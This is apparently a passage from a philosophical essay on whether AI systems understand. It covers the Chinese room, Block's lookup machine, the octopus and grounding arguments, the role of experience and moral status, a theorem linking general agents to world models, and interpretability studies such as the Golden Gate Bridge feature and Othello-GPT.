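In the brain-simulator reply, the program instead reproduces the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain as she reads a story and answers questions about it. If this program doesn't understand Chinese, it is hard to say why she does. Searle imagined the man operating a system of water pipes, with a valve for each connection between her neurons. The man follows rules for opening and closing the valves until the system produces an answer in Chinese. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. The pipes copy the pattern of the brain's activity, but in his view they lack its power to produce thought, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

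A simulated rainstorm isn't wet, but a computer that simulates a calculation really does calculate, and one that simulates a chess player really does play chess. The two sides disagree about whether understanding is like rain, as Searle's argument requires, or like calculation, as his opponents' position requires. The water pipe example doesn't settle this, because we could react the same way to a brain. If we knew nothing about people and someone showed us a kilogram or so of cells exchanging chemicals, we would probably find it obvious that it didn't understand anything either.

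Kim, in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar* (2026), argues that the Chinese room persuades people because they picture a computer as following fixed rules that somebody wrote in advance. They also picture its symbols as separate, so that "mountain" is no more closely related to "river" than to any other word. This was a fair description of AI in 1980. But a language model's procedure comes from training rather than from a programmer, and its vectors place related words near one another. Kim argues only that people can't simply apply an intuition about a man with a rulebook to such a system, not that the room's conclusion is false.

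Searle had partly anticipated this objection. He said that his argument didn't depend on the details of Schank's program, and that a person could follow any program without understanding. So he could, in principle, carry out a language model's arithmetic by hand. For a model with 100 billion adjustable numbers, this would take roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions for each token, such as the "un" in "unhappiness". At one a second, a single token would take him more than 6,000 years. The premise that form is not enough for content may still be true of such a system, but the main evidence for the premise was an intuition, and it's doubtful that anyone has a reliable intuition about what happens in a system like this.

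Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi, in *Understanding without Consciousness* (2026), think that today's language models understand, but agree with Searle that the room he described doesn't, because its rulebook is too primitive to model what the symbols mean. This concedes too much, since Searle's description includes answers indistinguishable from a native speaker's, which a primitive rulebook couldn't produce. To produce them, the rulebook would have to be far more elaborate than the picture of a man turning pages suggests.

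### Block's machine

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) makes a more precise case that good answers aren't enough for intelligence. It argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. Two systems could behave identically in all actual and possible circumstances, yet only one of them might be intelligent. Block uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason, but most of what he says also applies to understanding.

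Block first gives his opponents the best definition of intelligence he can. The Turing test makes intelligence depend on what human judges think, and judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else they thought of when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Judges may also be prejudiced against a machine that thinks well but in an unfamiliar style. Block therefore removes the judge and considers the proposal that a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone might say to it. A system can't meet this definition by luck, or because the judge asked easy questions.

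Block then describes a machine that would meet the definition for a conversation of some fixed length, say an hour. Someone can type only a finite number of things in an hour, so programmers could in principle write out and store every possible conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible. After each remark from the judge, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and prints the next line. The machine is a lookup table like LOOK-UP, but far larger. It would respond sensibly to anything the judge said, and Block thinks it would have no intelligence at all. The intelligence in its replies would belong to the programmers who wrote them.

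Block accepts that a system could be intelligent without processing information as humans do. He imagines that we meet Martians, trade with them, read their articles and enjoy their films, and later find that their psychological mechanisms are very different from ours. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that they weren't intelligent. He claims only that some ways of producing sensible behaviour don't count as intelligence, and that looking up a stored reply is one of them.

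In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than the process inside it, shows that it lacks intelligence. A judge might expose the machine by asking about something that happened after the programmers finished their work, since the table can't contain a reply based on knowledge of it. But the machine could say that it hasn't seen the news, as a person might. It is hard to find a remark that would expose every such table, because the programmers are assumed to have anticipated every remark.

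Nobody could build the machine. Suppose the judge makes only 20 remarks and chooses each from only 10,000 possibilities, which is a gross underestimate. The table would need replies for 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, different conversations, which is about the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe. A longer conversation would require vastly more.

Block's main point is about what intelligence is, so the table's impossible size does not affect it. If intelligence were just the capacity to respond sensibly, the machine would have it even if the universe had no room for the machine. But the size does matter when judging a real machine by its behaviour. Since no table could be large enough, a machine that converses sensibly about anything for an hour must produce its replies in some way that needs less storage. Good behaviour is therefore better evidence about what is inside a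 system than the thought experiment seems to suggest.

The competence reading was a claim about every possible machine, so Block's machine is a serious problem for it. A defender could say that an hour's conversation is not the full range of human intellectual work, but the programmers could extend the table to cover a lifetime and include images and movements as well as words. It seems better to claim only that any generally able machine small enough to exist would have to understand, which Block's example does not refute.

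Language models are not tables of this kind. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of the debate, Millière and Buckner (2026) point out that the models memorize some passages word for word, but have a limited capacity to memorize and produce text that is not in their training data. A more careful sceptic says that the models interpolate, meaning that they handle a new case by blending similar ones from training. An improved LOOK-UP could do this too. For a fall of 2.5 seconds, it would average its entries for two and three seconds, about 19.6 and 44.1 metres if we ignore the air, and return 31.9 metres, which is quite close to EQUATION's answer of 30.6. But if the table stops at ten seconds, averaging its entries gives no sensible answer for a fall of a hundred seconds. A system that interpolates can do well on many new questions and still fail when a question is unlike anything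 in its training.

### Symbols, things and an octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad restated Searle's worry as a problem about grounding, the connection between a symbol and the thing in the world it stands for. Suppose someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads her only to more Chinese symbols, so she never finds out what any of them mean. Some words must get their meaning from something other than words, and Harnad thought that this had to come from perceiving and acting. Other words can then be learned from descriptions that use the words already connected to the world. For example, someone who has seen horses and stripes can learn what "zebra" means from a description.

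Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this idea to language models in 2020. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) recounts their example. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in their messages, but has never seen the things they write about. Eventually it impersonates one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to defend herself, the octopus has nothing useful to say. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning, no matter how much text it is trained on. In 2021 Bender and others called language models "stochastic parrots", because they combine pieces of language according to how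 likely they are to occur together, without reference to meaning.

The octopus story contains a prediction about behaviour and a claim about meaning. The prediction that the octopus will fail when it matters has not been a good guide to language models, which now give reasonable advice on how to fend off a bear. This is partly because they trained on text by countless people, including many who have written about bears, while the octopus overheard only two people chatting. The claim about meaning is that even a system that gave perfect advice would not know what "bear" means. No amount of good advice could refute this, so the dispute has to be about what meaning is.

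The goal that shaped a system doesn't fully describe how the system works. Evolution shaped animals to reproduce, but that doesn't mean an animal finding its way home is only reproducing. The parrot comparison can also lead people to argue that a model trained to predict tokens only predicts tokens, and so can't reason or understand. Millière and Buckner call this mistake the redescription fallacy. Later stages of training also reward models for things other than prediction, such as helpful or accurate answers.

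### Whether words could be enough

Bender and Koller assume that a word gets its meaning from a connection between its user and the world. Philosophers have challenged this assumption in several ways, with varying success.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that a concept's meaning comes largely from its relations with other concepts. Perpetual motion machines don't exist and nobody can point to justice, but people understand both terms because they know how they relate to others, such as "energy" or "fairness". Text contains a great deal of evidence about such relations, so a system could learn them from text alone, as could the octopus if it heard enough.

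This seems plausible for "justice", but less so for "bear". We can learn from relations among words that bears are larger than foxes and eat salmon, but a pattern of relations may fit more than one set of things. A street map with no labels might fit two towns with the same layout, and studying the map wouldn't show which one it represents. Millière and Buckner raise further difficulties. If a word's meaning depends on all its relations, any change in the network might change the meaning of everything in it. It's also unclear whether the statistical relations a model learns are the right kind, since the theory is about which statements follow from which. And the version of the theory that Block developed in the 1980s included relations with what a person perceives and does, which a text-only model lacks.

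Another reply is that speakers can get their words' connection with the world from other people. Someone who has never looked through a telescope can talk about the Andromeda galaxy, because she got the name from people who got it from others, in a chain that leads back to astronomers who observed it. Saul Kripke showed that this works even when the speaker is badly mistaken. Many people know of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano only as the man who discovered certain axioms of arithmetic, which Richard Dedekind found first. When they credit Peano with the discovery, they are still referring to him, but what they say about him is false. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that a language model's words may refer in the same way, because the model learned them from human speakers.

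Kripke also required a speaker to intend to use the name for the same thing as the person she got it from, and a language model may have no intentions. Millière and Buckner describe several recent attempts to solve this problem. Koch (2025) argues that a model's design can replace the intention, because developers build the model to continue existing patterns of use. Pepp (2025) thinks that no intention is needed, since people sometimes refer to things without meaning to. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare a model's output with a library's books, which have meaning because of the people who wrote them. But they notice that models also seem to invent names for new things, such as the parts of a picture they have just made out of typed characters. The library comparison doesn't explain these names, because a model can't have inherited them from anyone. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that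 it might be right to credit models with intentions if doing so best explains what they do.

The reply from borrowed reference, if it succeeds, shows that a language model's words have meaning, but it leaves open whether the model understands them. A photocopy of a letter about Andromeda is about Andromeda, but the photocopier doesn't understand astronomy. Similarly, on the borrowing view the octopus's word "coconut" refers to coconuts because the octopus got the word from people who had seen them, but the octopus still couldn't help with the bear. Borg (2025) accepts a similar distinction. She holds that a model's sentences have meaning because the model defers to the community whose language it uses, but that the model lacks original intentionality, or aboutness of its own, which conscious understanding would require.

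Models that work with images and take actions differ from the octopus, which could do neither. Bender and Koller also imagined a system trained on program code without ever seeing what the programs did when run. But current systems can write a program, run it and read the error message. As van Duijn and colleagues point out, a system that deletes a file and can no longer open it gets feedback from the world on its use of the words "file" and "delete". This is the kind of connection Harnad asked for, at least for a small part of the vocabulary. However, the feedback mostly reaches the model as text, and it changes the model's adjustable numbers only if developers later use it for training. Van Duijn and colleagues know of no test of whether acting this way changes how a model represents word meanings.

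Sceptics also disagree about whether cameras and the ability to act would help a machine understand. People who accept the octopus argument because the octopus never saw a coconut should expect a machine with the right experience of coconuts to do better. Searle had already rejected this in his answer to the robot reply, arguing that a camera would only give the man in the room more symbols. Someone who uses both arguments against language models has to choose between them once the model is connected to a robot.

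Millière and Buckner, drawing on Millière's work with Dimitri Coelho Mollo, think that whether a model represents the world depends on whether training selected its internal states for carrying information about the world. Images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Training a model to predict the next token doesn't obviously select for such states, since it rewards the model for matching the text, whether or not the text is true. But developers then train models on people's preferences between answers, and people prefer accurate answers. This later training could give some of the model's states the function of tracking facts, as evolution gave a frog's visual system the function of tracking flies.

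This argument explains how a text-only system could have representations that are about the world and can be mistaken about it. Its weak point is the training on preferences, because people who compare two answers can reward only what looks accurate to them. Where they can't check, they may reward answers for sounding right. The argument is probably stronger for subjects in which developers can check answers reliably.

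Experts still disagree about whether a language model could understand language. In a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language and computers, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could do so in some non-trivial sense. Van Duijn and colleagues now think that neither "stochastic parrot" nor "full understander" fits the evidence, and that the disagreement is partly about words. Millière and Buckner likewise think the answer depends on which theory of meaning one accepts. The octopus argument, which was meant to show that no system trained on text could learn meaning, is somewhat weaker than it was in 2020. There are now several serious accounts of how such a system could learn meaning, though none of them shows that any particular model does.

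### Whether understanding needs experience

The Chinese room is convincing partly because the man has no experience of understanding Chinese and sees the symbols only as squiggles. The physicist Roger Penrose says that, as people normally use the words, intelligence requires understanding and understanding requires some awareness. If he is right, a machine without consciousness understands nothing, no matter how its symbols connect with the world.

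A person might read that the Sun has 1,300,000 times the volume of the Earth, believe it, and work out that half the Sun would have room for 650,000 Earths. If she then sees a picture of the two to scale, with the Earth as a dot beside an enormous disc, she may feel that she has only now understood how big the Sun is, even though nobody has told her a new fact and she already believed the figure.

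The philosopher David Bourget distinguishes grasping something from merely believing it. A person who has never seen colours may believe that ripe tomatoes are red because others have told him so, without grasping it. One theory is that grasping something means being able to draw the right conclusions from it. Bourget prefers the theory that it means having a certain kind of conscious experience. Galen Strawson gives a related example, in which a Frenchman and an Englishman who knows no French listen to the news in French. They hear the same sounds, but their experience is clearly different, and Strawson thinks the difference is an experience of understanding.

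Most people will agree that there is such an experience. But the example of the Sun only weakly supports the further claim that understanding consists in this experience or can't occur without it, because the picture also gave the reader information. Before she saw it, she might have guessed that thousands of Earths would fit side by side across the Sun. The picture gave her a rough idea of the real number, which is about 109. She can now answer questions that she would have got wrong before, so the theory that grasping is drawing the right conclusions explains the change too.

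She may feel she understands the Sun's size better than she does. The Sun has about 1,300,000 times the Earth's volume, but a flat picture shows area, and the Sun's disc covers only about 12,000 times the area of the Earth's. Unless she allows for the missing dimension, she will picture the Sun as about a hundred times too small, while feeling strongly that she has finally grasped its size. This fits the finding that people often feel they understand how a helicopter flies when they don't.

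To test whether the experience itself matters, we have to keep the abilities the same and remove the experience. Some people can't form mental images. Suppose one of them is an astronomer who can answer any question about the relative sizes of the Sun and the planets immediately and correctly, but never has the feeling that the picture produced. It would be strange to say that she doesn't understand how big the Sun is. Bourget's side could reply that she must have some other conscious experience of the fact, without an image. That may be true, but if any experience will do, the example of the picture no longer shows which experience understanding requires.

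People also understand things while having no relevant conscious experience. A doctor in dreamless sleep still understands asthma. Those who think consciousness is necessary can answer that she understands it only because she could think about it consciously if she woke up. Searle came to hold a similar view about unconscious mental states in general. This answer is consistent, but its defenders need to explain why her understanding depends on the possibility of conscious thought rather than on her ability to diagnose and treat asthma, which she would also have when she woke up.

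Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi argue that understanding doesn't need consciousness. One of their examples is the mathematical idea of a group, which emerged from the work of Évariste Galois and others. The definition had many consequences that nobody had yet thought of, so the meaning of the idea extends beyond anyone's experience of it. This is plausible as a claim about mathematics, but it doesn't show that something with no experience can understand mathematics. A textbook that states the definition also contains those consequences implicitly, without understanding anything. The two also quote Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who suggests retiring the idea of "fake understanding" until somebody can say how to tell it from real understanding. That is good advice for people who design tests, but Searle would answer that the question is what understanding is, not how to detect it. He gave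 the same answer to people who asked how he knew that anybody else understood anything.

Whether understanding requires experience probably depends on the subject. Understanding why planets stay in orbit seems to mean knowing what depends on what, and no one has given a convincing reason why this should require experience. Understanding what red looks like does seem to require it, because how red looks is itself an experience. Grief is somewhere in between, because it has causes and effects as well as a feeling.

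### What would follow about moral status

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that people can wrong the being itself and not only its owner. On a widely held view, moral status requires the capacity for good or bad experiences. If so, a machine that understood a great deal but experienced nothing would have no moral status. Switching it off would not harm it, even if it was discussing its own destruction at the time and understood the discussion very well.

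Other philosophers think that having goals, or being able to act for reasons, could be enough for moral status even without experience. On this view, a machine's understanding might be relevant to its moral status, because a system that understands its situation is closer to being an agent with interests. But understanding wouldn't be enough here either, since a machine might explain perfectly how a heart works and have no goals that anyone could frustrate.

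A machine that didn't understand anything might still have moral status. A newborn baby understands very little and can be in severe pain. Judging whether people could wrong a machine therefore requires evidence about its experience, or perhaps its goals, which a test of understanding doesn't provide. This is easy to forget when a system talks. Van Duijn and colleagues cite a study in which most of a representative sample of Americans attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT, and those who used it more often tended to attribute more.

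## Whether general competence requires a model of the world

The Chinese room and Block's machine are attempts to describe competence without understanding. The best argument that competence requires understanding is based on a mathematical proof. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) showed that any agent (a system that chooses actions) able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned how its environment responds to its actions. A world model is an internal representation that a system can use to predict what happens next, including after its own actions. If general competence requires a world model, and a system with a world model understands the world, then an AGI would have to understand at least the world it acts in. The proof gives good support, within limits, to the first premise, but the support for the second is much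 weaker.

### Environments, goals and failure

An environment in the proof consists of a list of states, a list of actions and, for each state and action, the probability of every state that could come next. For example, a delivery robot might work in an office with a sticky door. One state is facing the closed door, and one action is pushing it. The door opens with probability P, say 0.3, and then swings shut again. Both lists are finite. The probabilities never change, and they depend only on the current state and action. The robot can always tell which state it is in, and it can eventually get from any state to any other.

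A goal is something to bring about now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form a sequence, whose depth n is the number of sub-goals in it. For example, "go to the kitchen, then the lift, then the charger" has a depth of 3. A goal can also consist of alternatives, either of which is enough to meet it. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a faulty machine or find an engineer. If the repair is difficult, the robot should probably look for the engineer, unless engineers are hard to find. To do well, it has to choose the alternative that is more likely to succeed.

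The failure rate δ is the largest fraction by which the agent's success rate may fall short of the best possible agent's on any goal up to depth n. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.25 must succeed at least 60%. The comparison is with the best possible agent because some goals depend mostly on luck. The proof applies regardless of how the agent works or was trained.

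### How choices reveal probabilities

Suppose the robot must turn left or right before pushing the door 50 times. If it turns left, it succeeds only if the door opens at most 10 times. If it turns right, it succeeds only if the door opens more than 10 times. A door that opens 30% of the time will very probably open more than 10 times in 50 pushes, so a competent robot turns right.

The questioner then raises the threshold from 10 to 11, 12 and so on. A perfect robot turns right at every threshold up to 14 and first turns left at 15, because the door has about a 57% chance of opening at most 15 times. An observer can divide 15 by 50 and conclude that P is about 0.3, without looking inside the robot or seeing the door. The observer can recover all of the environment's probabilities by doing the same for every state, action and outcome.

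An imperfect robot may choose the worse alternative when the two have similar chances of success. With a failure rate of 0.5, it can do so only if the worse alternative is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. For the sticky door, its first left turn could come at 14, 15 or 16, so the observer's estimate would be between 0.28 and 0.32.

In general, if P̂ is the observer's estimate, Richens and colleagues proved that

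|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Fifty pushes correspond to a depth of 101, because each push involves two sub-goals and the first turn adds one more. For P = 0.5 and n = 101, the error is at most about 0.07 if δ = 0 and 0.10 if δ = 0.5. The actual error may be much smaller, as it was for the door. The limit also shrinks as the goals get deeper. Even an agent that usually fails, achieving only a tenth of the best possible success rate, would have to encode P to within 0.07 if it maintained that rate on every goal to a depth of 1,001.

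For rare events, the error can be larger than the probability itself. When P = 0.01, n = 101 and δ = 0, it can be about 0.014. A one-in-a-hundred event has about a 61% chance of never happening in 50 tries, so a perfect agent would bet that it won't happen, and so would an agent that believed it was impossible. Their bets would first differ at 69 tries, when the event becomes more likely than not to happen at least once. The guarantee is therefore compatible with an agent that has never learned that the event can happen. This would be a serious gap in an agent that prescribed a drug to which one patient in a hundred reacts badly.

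Richens and colleagues also proved that no model of the world can be recovered from agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to produce the desired result at the next step. A doctor who always picks the drug most likely to ease a patient's breathing within a minute need not know whether it works for 90% of patients or 9%. She may know the percentage, but we can't infer it from her choices.

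### Brooks and the world as its own model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite view, that intelligent behaviour does not need a model of the world because the world is its own best model. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes mobile robots that worked without supervision in ordinary offices. He built them without a central system, from many parallel parts that were each connected directly to the world through perception and action. A robot that can look at a chair doesn't need to store the chair's position, which would be out of date if someone moved the chair.

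Brooks later remarked that people often criticized him for advocating no representation at all. He objected mainly to the kind of model he said traditional AI researchers expected, an objective model of the world in which the machine identifies separate objects and tracks them over time. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical review with almost the same title as his paper, quotes both the remark and this description.

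Looking at the world is not enough in the sticky door example. The robot can see whether the door is open now, but not how often it will open in the next 50 pushes, and it has to turn left or right before the first push. When success depends on an early choice, the agent must already have some information about what is likely to happen. Brooks's robots could do without much of this information because they could keep checking as they went.

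The proof therefore refutes the claim that an agent could have general, long-term competence without learning how its world works. It doesn't refute Brooks's objection to a central model with an entry for every object, because the information might be spread across the agent's parts in a form nobody would recognize as a model. Learning an accurate model is difficult, and engineers had hoped to avoid that difficulty by training agents without one. Richens and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is no longer a good reason to leave the model out if a general agent has to learn the same information anyway.

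A 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby is often cited for a similar conclusion, that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues point out that it shows only that, under strong assumptions, a good controller has a fixed response to each state. That response could be the same for every state, so a heater that was always on could count as a model of the weather. The newer result avoids this problem because an observer can use the recovered probabilities to predict what the environment will do.

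### Agents that randomize, can't see or are good at only some things

The original proof covers agents that always make the same choice in the same circumstances and can see everything relevant. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed both restrictions.

An agent that chooses partly at random can hide some of its ignorance. If it tosses a coin between the two alternatives, it still achieves at least half the best possible success rate, but its choices reveal nothing about the door. The extended result therefore requires a failure rate below 0.5, and its limit on the error is looser. For P = 0.5, 50 tries and no failures, the limit is about 0.11 instead of 0.07. Cifuentes also showed that goals with only two alternatives are enough to recover the probabilities, so the agent doesn't need to be good at complicated goals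 with huge numbers of alternatives.

The extension to partly hidden environments is stranger, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Suppose the delivery robot works in complete darkness. It can wander at random, and since it has no time limit, it will eventually have pushed the door 50 times. It only has to get the first turn right, and for this it needs to know roughly how often the door opens, but little else about the office. It may achieve its goal without ever finding out that it has. Cifuentes notes that the result would fail if the goals were about what the agent observes instead of what actually happens, and might fail if slow agents were penalized.

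Another difficulty is that real agents do well at some goals and fail completely at others. Richens and colleagues tested their recovery procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All their agents failed completely at some goals, so the formula guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still worked well on average. With goals of depth 50, the mean error fell from about 0.16 for agents trained on 500 steps to 0.03 for those trained on 10,000. However, these agents were built to learn a model and plan with it, so the experiment shows that an observer can recover an existing model but doesn't test whether an agent designed without one would acquire one.

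Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, proved that uneven ability is unavoidable for a large class of imperfect agents, those that respond only to their current state and goal. For any failure rate below 100%, such an agent will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. No single failure rate therefore describes the agent at every depth. This is consistent with the original result, which sets a maximum depth. Lu and colleagues instead give guarantees for one outcome of one action at a time. In a maze with 625 positions, their agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door placed where its model had passed their accuracy check. When they put a pen and paper in places that had failed the check, it often went round in circles. A practical drawback is that whoever runs the check must already have a good estimate of the true probability.

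The definition of AGI compares a machine with people, while the theorem compares an agent with the best possible one. People fail completely at some tasks, so a machine could match them across the whole range of intellectual work without meeting the theorem's condition. An AGI would still plausibly need accurate information about the parts of the world in which it reliably carries out long plans. But as Lu and colleagues observe, it could have a completely wrong model of everything those plans don't involve.

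### From a world model to understanding

Researchers use "world model" in several senses, and Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous". *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) distinguishes models for understanding the present situation from models for predicting what comes next. For Richens and colleagues, a world model is any estimate of the environment's probabilities whose error has a known limit. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *Beyond World Models*, mean internal representations that track objects, their states and the rules by which they change. Proving that an AGI has a world model in the sense used by Richens and colleagues would not by itself prove that it has one in Gupta and Pruthi's sense.

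The theorem also covers only part of what an AGI would have to deal with. It applies to environments where an agent can always return to an earlier state, which isn't true of a hospital, because patients die. The probabilities in these environments also stay fixed, whereas real ones change when a virus mutates or a company replaces the sticky door. Richens and colleagues expect general competence to be even harder to achieve in more realistic environments, which seems right. But they say it isn't clear what an agent would have to learn about the hidden parts of such an environment.

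Much of what people try to understand isn't the result of anyone's next action. An agent could perfectly predict what each of its actions would do without knowing why the Roman Republic fell, whether a promise to a dead friend still counts, or why there are infinitely many prime numbers. Gupta and Pruthi argue that applying the theorem to mathematics, by treating each line of a proof as a state and each inference as an action, would capture checking a proof rather than understanding it. Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes by supposing a complete list of them, multiplying them all together and adding one. The result leaves a remainder of one when divided by any prime on the list, so it must have a prime factor that isn't on the list. A student could confirm every step without knowing why anyone would think of adding one.

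Gupta and Pruthi take another example from Douglas Hofstadter, who imagined a computer made of falling dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. When it tests 641, one domino never falls. A system that tracks the dominoes can explain this by the fact that none of the neighbouring dominoes fell either. A better explanation is that 641 is prime, and the domino belongs to the path that falls only when the machine finds a divisor.

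A system that tracks every domino still deserves some credit for understanding. If asked what would happen with 642, it could run through the whole cascade and answer correctly. A person who knows about primes would see at once that 642 is even, and could apply the same reasoning to a machine made of water pipes. The person understands much more than the system, but the difference is one of degree.

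Gupta and Pruthi also consider the reply that a world model could include more abstract states, such as "641 is prime". They answer that if anything can count as a state, nothing could refute the claim that understanding consists in having a world model, because its defenders could add whatever is missing to the states. This is a good objection to defining understanding as having a world model, but a weaker one when applied to a particular machine, which either has a state for primality or doesn't. The theorem doesn't help to decide whether it does, because it takes the list of states as given and concerns how accurately an agent has learned the probabilities of moving between them. Finding the right states is often the hard part of understanding something.

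Their third example is Niels Bohr's model of the atom, in which electrons jump between fixed orbits. Following Karl Popper, they hold that understanding this theory requires knowing that Bohr wanted to explain why atoms give off light only at certain frequencies. This is less convincing, because a student who can work out the frequencies from the orbits understands a good deal about the model, even if she is wrong about what Bohr set out to explain.

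Even where the theorem applies, the agent may not know what causes what. If two things change in the same step, such as a patient's airways narrowing and her blood oxygen falling, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next may not show which caused the other. An agent can achieve its goals in that environment without knowing. But earlier work by Richens and Everitt showed that an agent able to adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. An AGI would need to adapt in this way, since people do. This result is a better basis for inferring understanding from competence, because a causal model represents how things depend on one another, though the result also assumes a more adaptable agent.

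The theorem also doesn't require the information to be unified. In the environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the recovered model is a list of 2,000 probabilities, one for each combination of state, action and next state. This is closer to LOOK-UP, which had a stored list of falling distances, than to EQUATION, which had a single formula. A real environment has far too many states for such a list, so an agent would have to find patterns that apply to many states at once. This is a good reason to expect some unity in practice, but it depends on the size of the environment and isn't part of the proof.

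The proof also doesn't show that the agent uses the model or could explain it. An outsider could work out roughly how often houses burn down from an insurer's price list, but the clerk who reads out the prices may know nothing about fires. A programmer could give the delivery robot a table of 51 answers, left or right for each threshold from 0 to 50, and a fixed routine for returning to the door and pushing it. The robot would then do as well on these goals as any agent could, and an observer could recover the figure of 0.3 from its choices. But the robot would never calculate with that figure, and it couldn't tell anyone how often the door opens. Richens and colleagues claim only that an agent's choices encode a world model, not that the agent plans with it or knows anything in a deeper sense.

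How much the theorem adds therefore depends on what understanding is. On an ability-based account, an agent that reliably makes the right choice among so many alternatives already understands something about its environment, and the theorem isn't needed to show it. A model-based account requires a representation that the agent uses, and the theorem doesn't show that there is one. It does rule out the common sceptical view that a machine could be generally competent at long plans while containing no information about how the world works. Since a table of every possible goal would be as impossible to build as Block's machine, a general agent would have to work out most of its choices, probably from something like a model. Researchers have to look inside a real system to find out whether it does this, as they did with Othello-GPT, a network trained on the moves of a board game.

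## What has been found inside language models

The proof by Richens and colleagues shows what can be concluded about an agent from its choices alone. Researchers studying a language model can also record every number the network computes while it processes a sentence, change some of those numbers, and run the sentence again, which nobody can do with a brain. In the field of mechanistic interpretability, researchers use these methods to try to work out what procedure a trained network follows.

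Beckmann and Queloz sort the findings into three levels of understanding. At the lowest level, a network connects different descriptions of the same thing, much as a person does with a concept. At the second level, it tracks the state of the world, including changes. At the highest level, it has found a principle from which many facts follow. The best-known experiment at each level dates from 2023 or 2024 and used either a very small network or a model that is now old.

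### Concepts: the Golden Gate Bridge

Each layer of a language model produces a vector, or list of numbers, for every token. If the list had only two numbers, we could draw it as a point on a sheet of paper, and "up and to the right" would be a direction on the sheet. Real lists have thousands of numbers, but the idea of a direction still applies. Many researchers think a network represents a property such as furriness as a direction, and that a vector extends further in that direction the more strongly the network represents furriness. They call such a direction a feature.

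Features are hard to find because a network can have more of them than there are numbers in each vector. Their directions overlap slightly, so each number contributes to many features. To separate them, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to approximate each vector by combining a few items from a list much longer than the vector. They then look at which texts activate an item most strongly and name it after what those texts have in common.

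In 2024 Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, did this with Claude 3 Sonnet and found millions of features. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the model was processing its name, a description such as "the colored bridge in SF", a text in another language or a photograph. It might respond weakly to other bridges or San Francisco sights, but it responded most strongly only to this bridge, which suggested it wasn't simply a feature for bridges or famous landmarks.

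The researchers then fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the unaltered model answered that it was an artificial intelligence and had none. The altered model answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described the bridge's towers and cables as its own. It also turned conversations on other subjects to the bridge.

The amplification matters because a name for a feature is weak evidence by itself. Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders find interpretable features even in untrained networks with random weights. A random network's features couldn't steer a conversation towards a bridge, so the one in Claude clearly influenced what the model wrote. But the feature was set to ten times its maximum, which is far outside normal operation. The experiment shows that the feature can push the model towards the bridge, but it is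 less clear how much the model relies on it when answering an ordinary question about San Francisco.

A person who can recognize a bridge under many descriptions may still know very little about it. Beckmann and Queloz therefore call this ability the foundation of understanding, and look for further understanding at the higher levels.

### States of the world: Othello

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves doesn't directly show what is on the board, because a disc that was black three moves ago may now be white.

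In 2023 Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in lists of Othello moves such as "E3, D3, C5". They gave it neither the rules nor a picture of the board, but it learned to produce legal moves reliably. To check that it hadn't just memorized games, they removed every game that began with one particular opening move, about a quarter of the possible games, from its training. It still produced legal moves in those games.

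They then tried to read the board from the model's internal numbers, using small programs called probes. A probe learns to predict from the numbers in one layer whether a square is empty, black or white. Simple probes, which can only detect a direction, did badly. More complicated ones had error rates as low as 1.7%. This left room for doubt, because a complicated probe might be computing the board from scattered information. Similarly, a meteorologist can find the jet stream in a climate model's output even if nothing in the model represents it.

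Nanda and colleagues removed much of this doubt later that year by using simple probes to look for the discs of the player about to move and those of the opponent, rather than black and white discs. The probes identified almost every square correctly. The model had stored the board in a simple form, with discs represented as "mine" or "yours", which suits a model that has to find moves for each player in turn.

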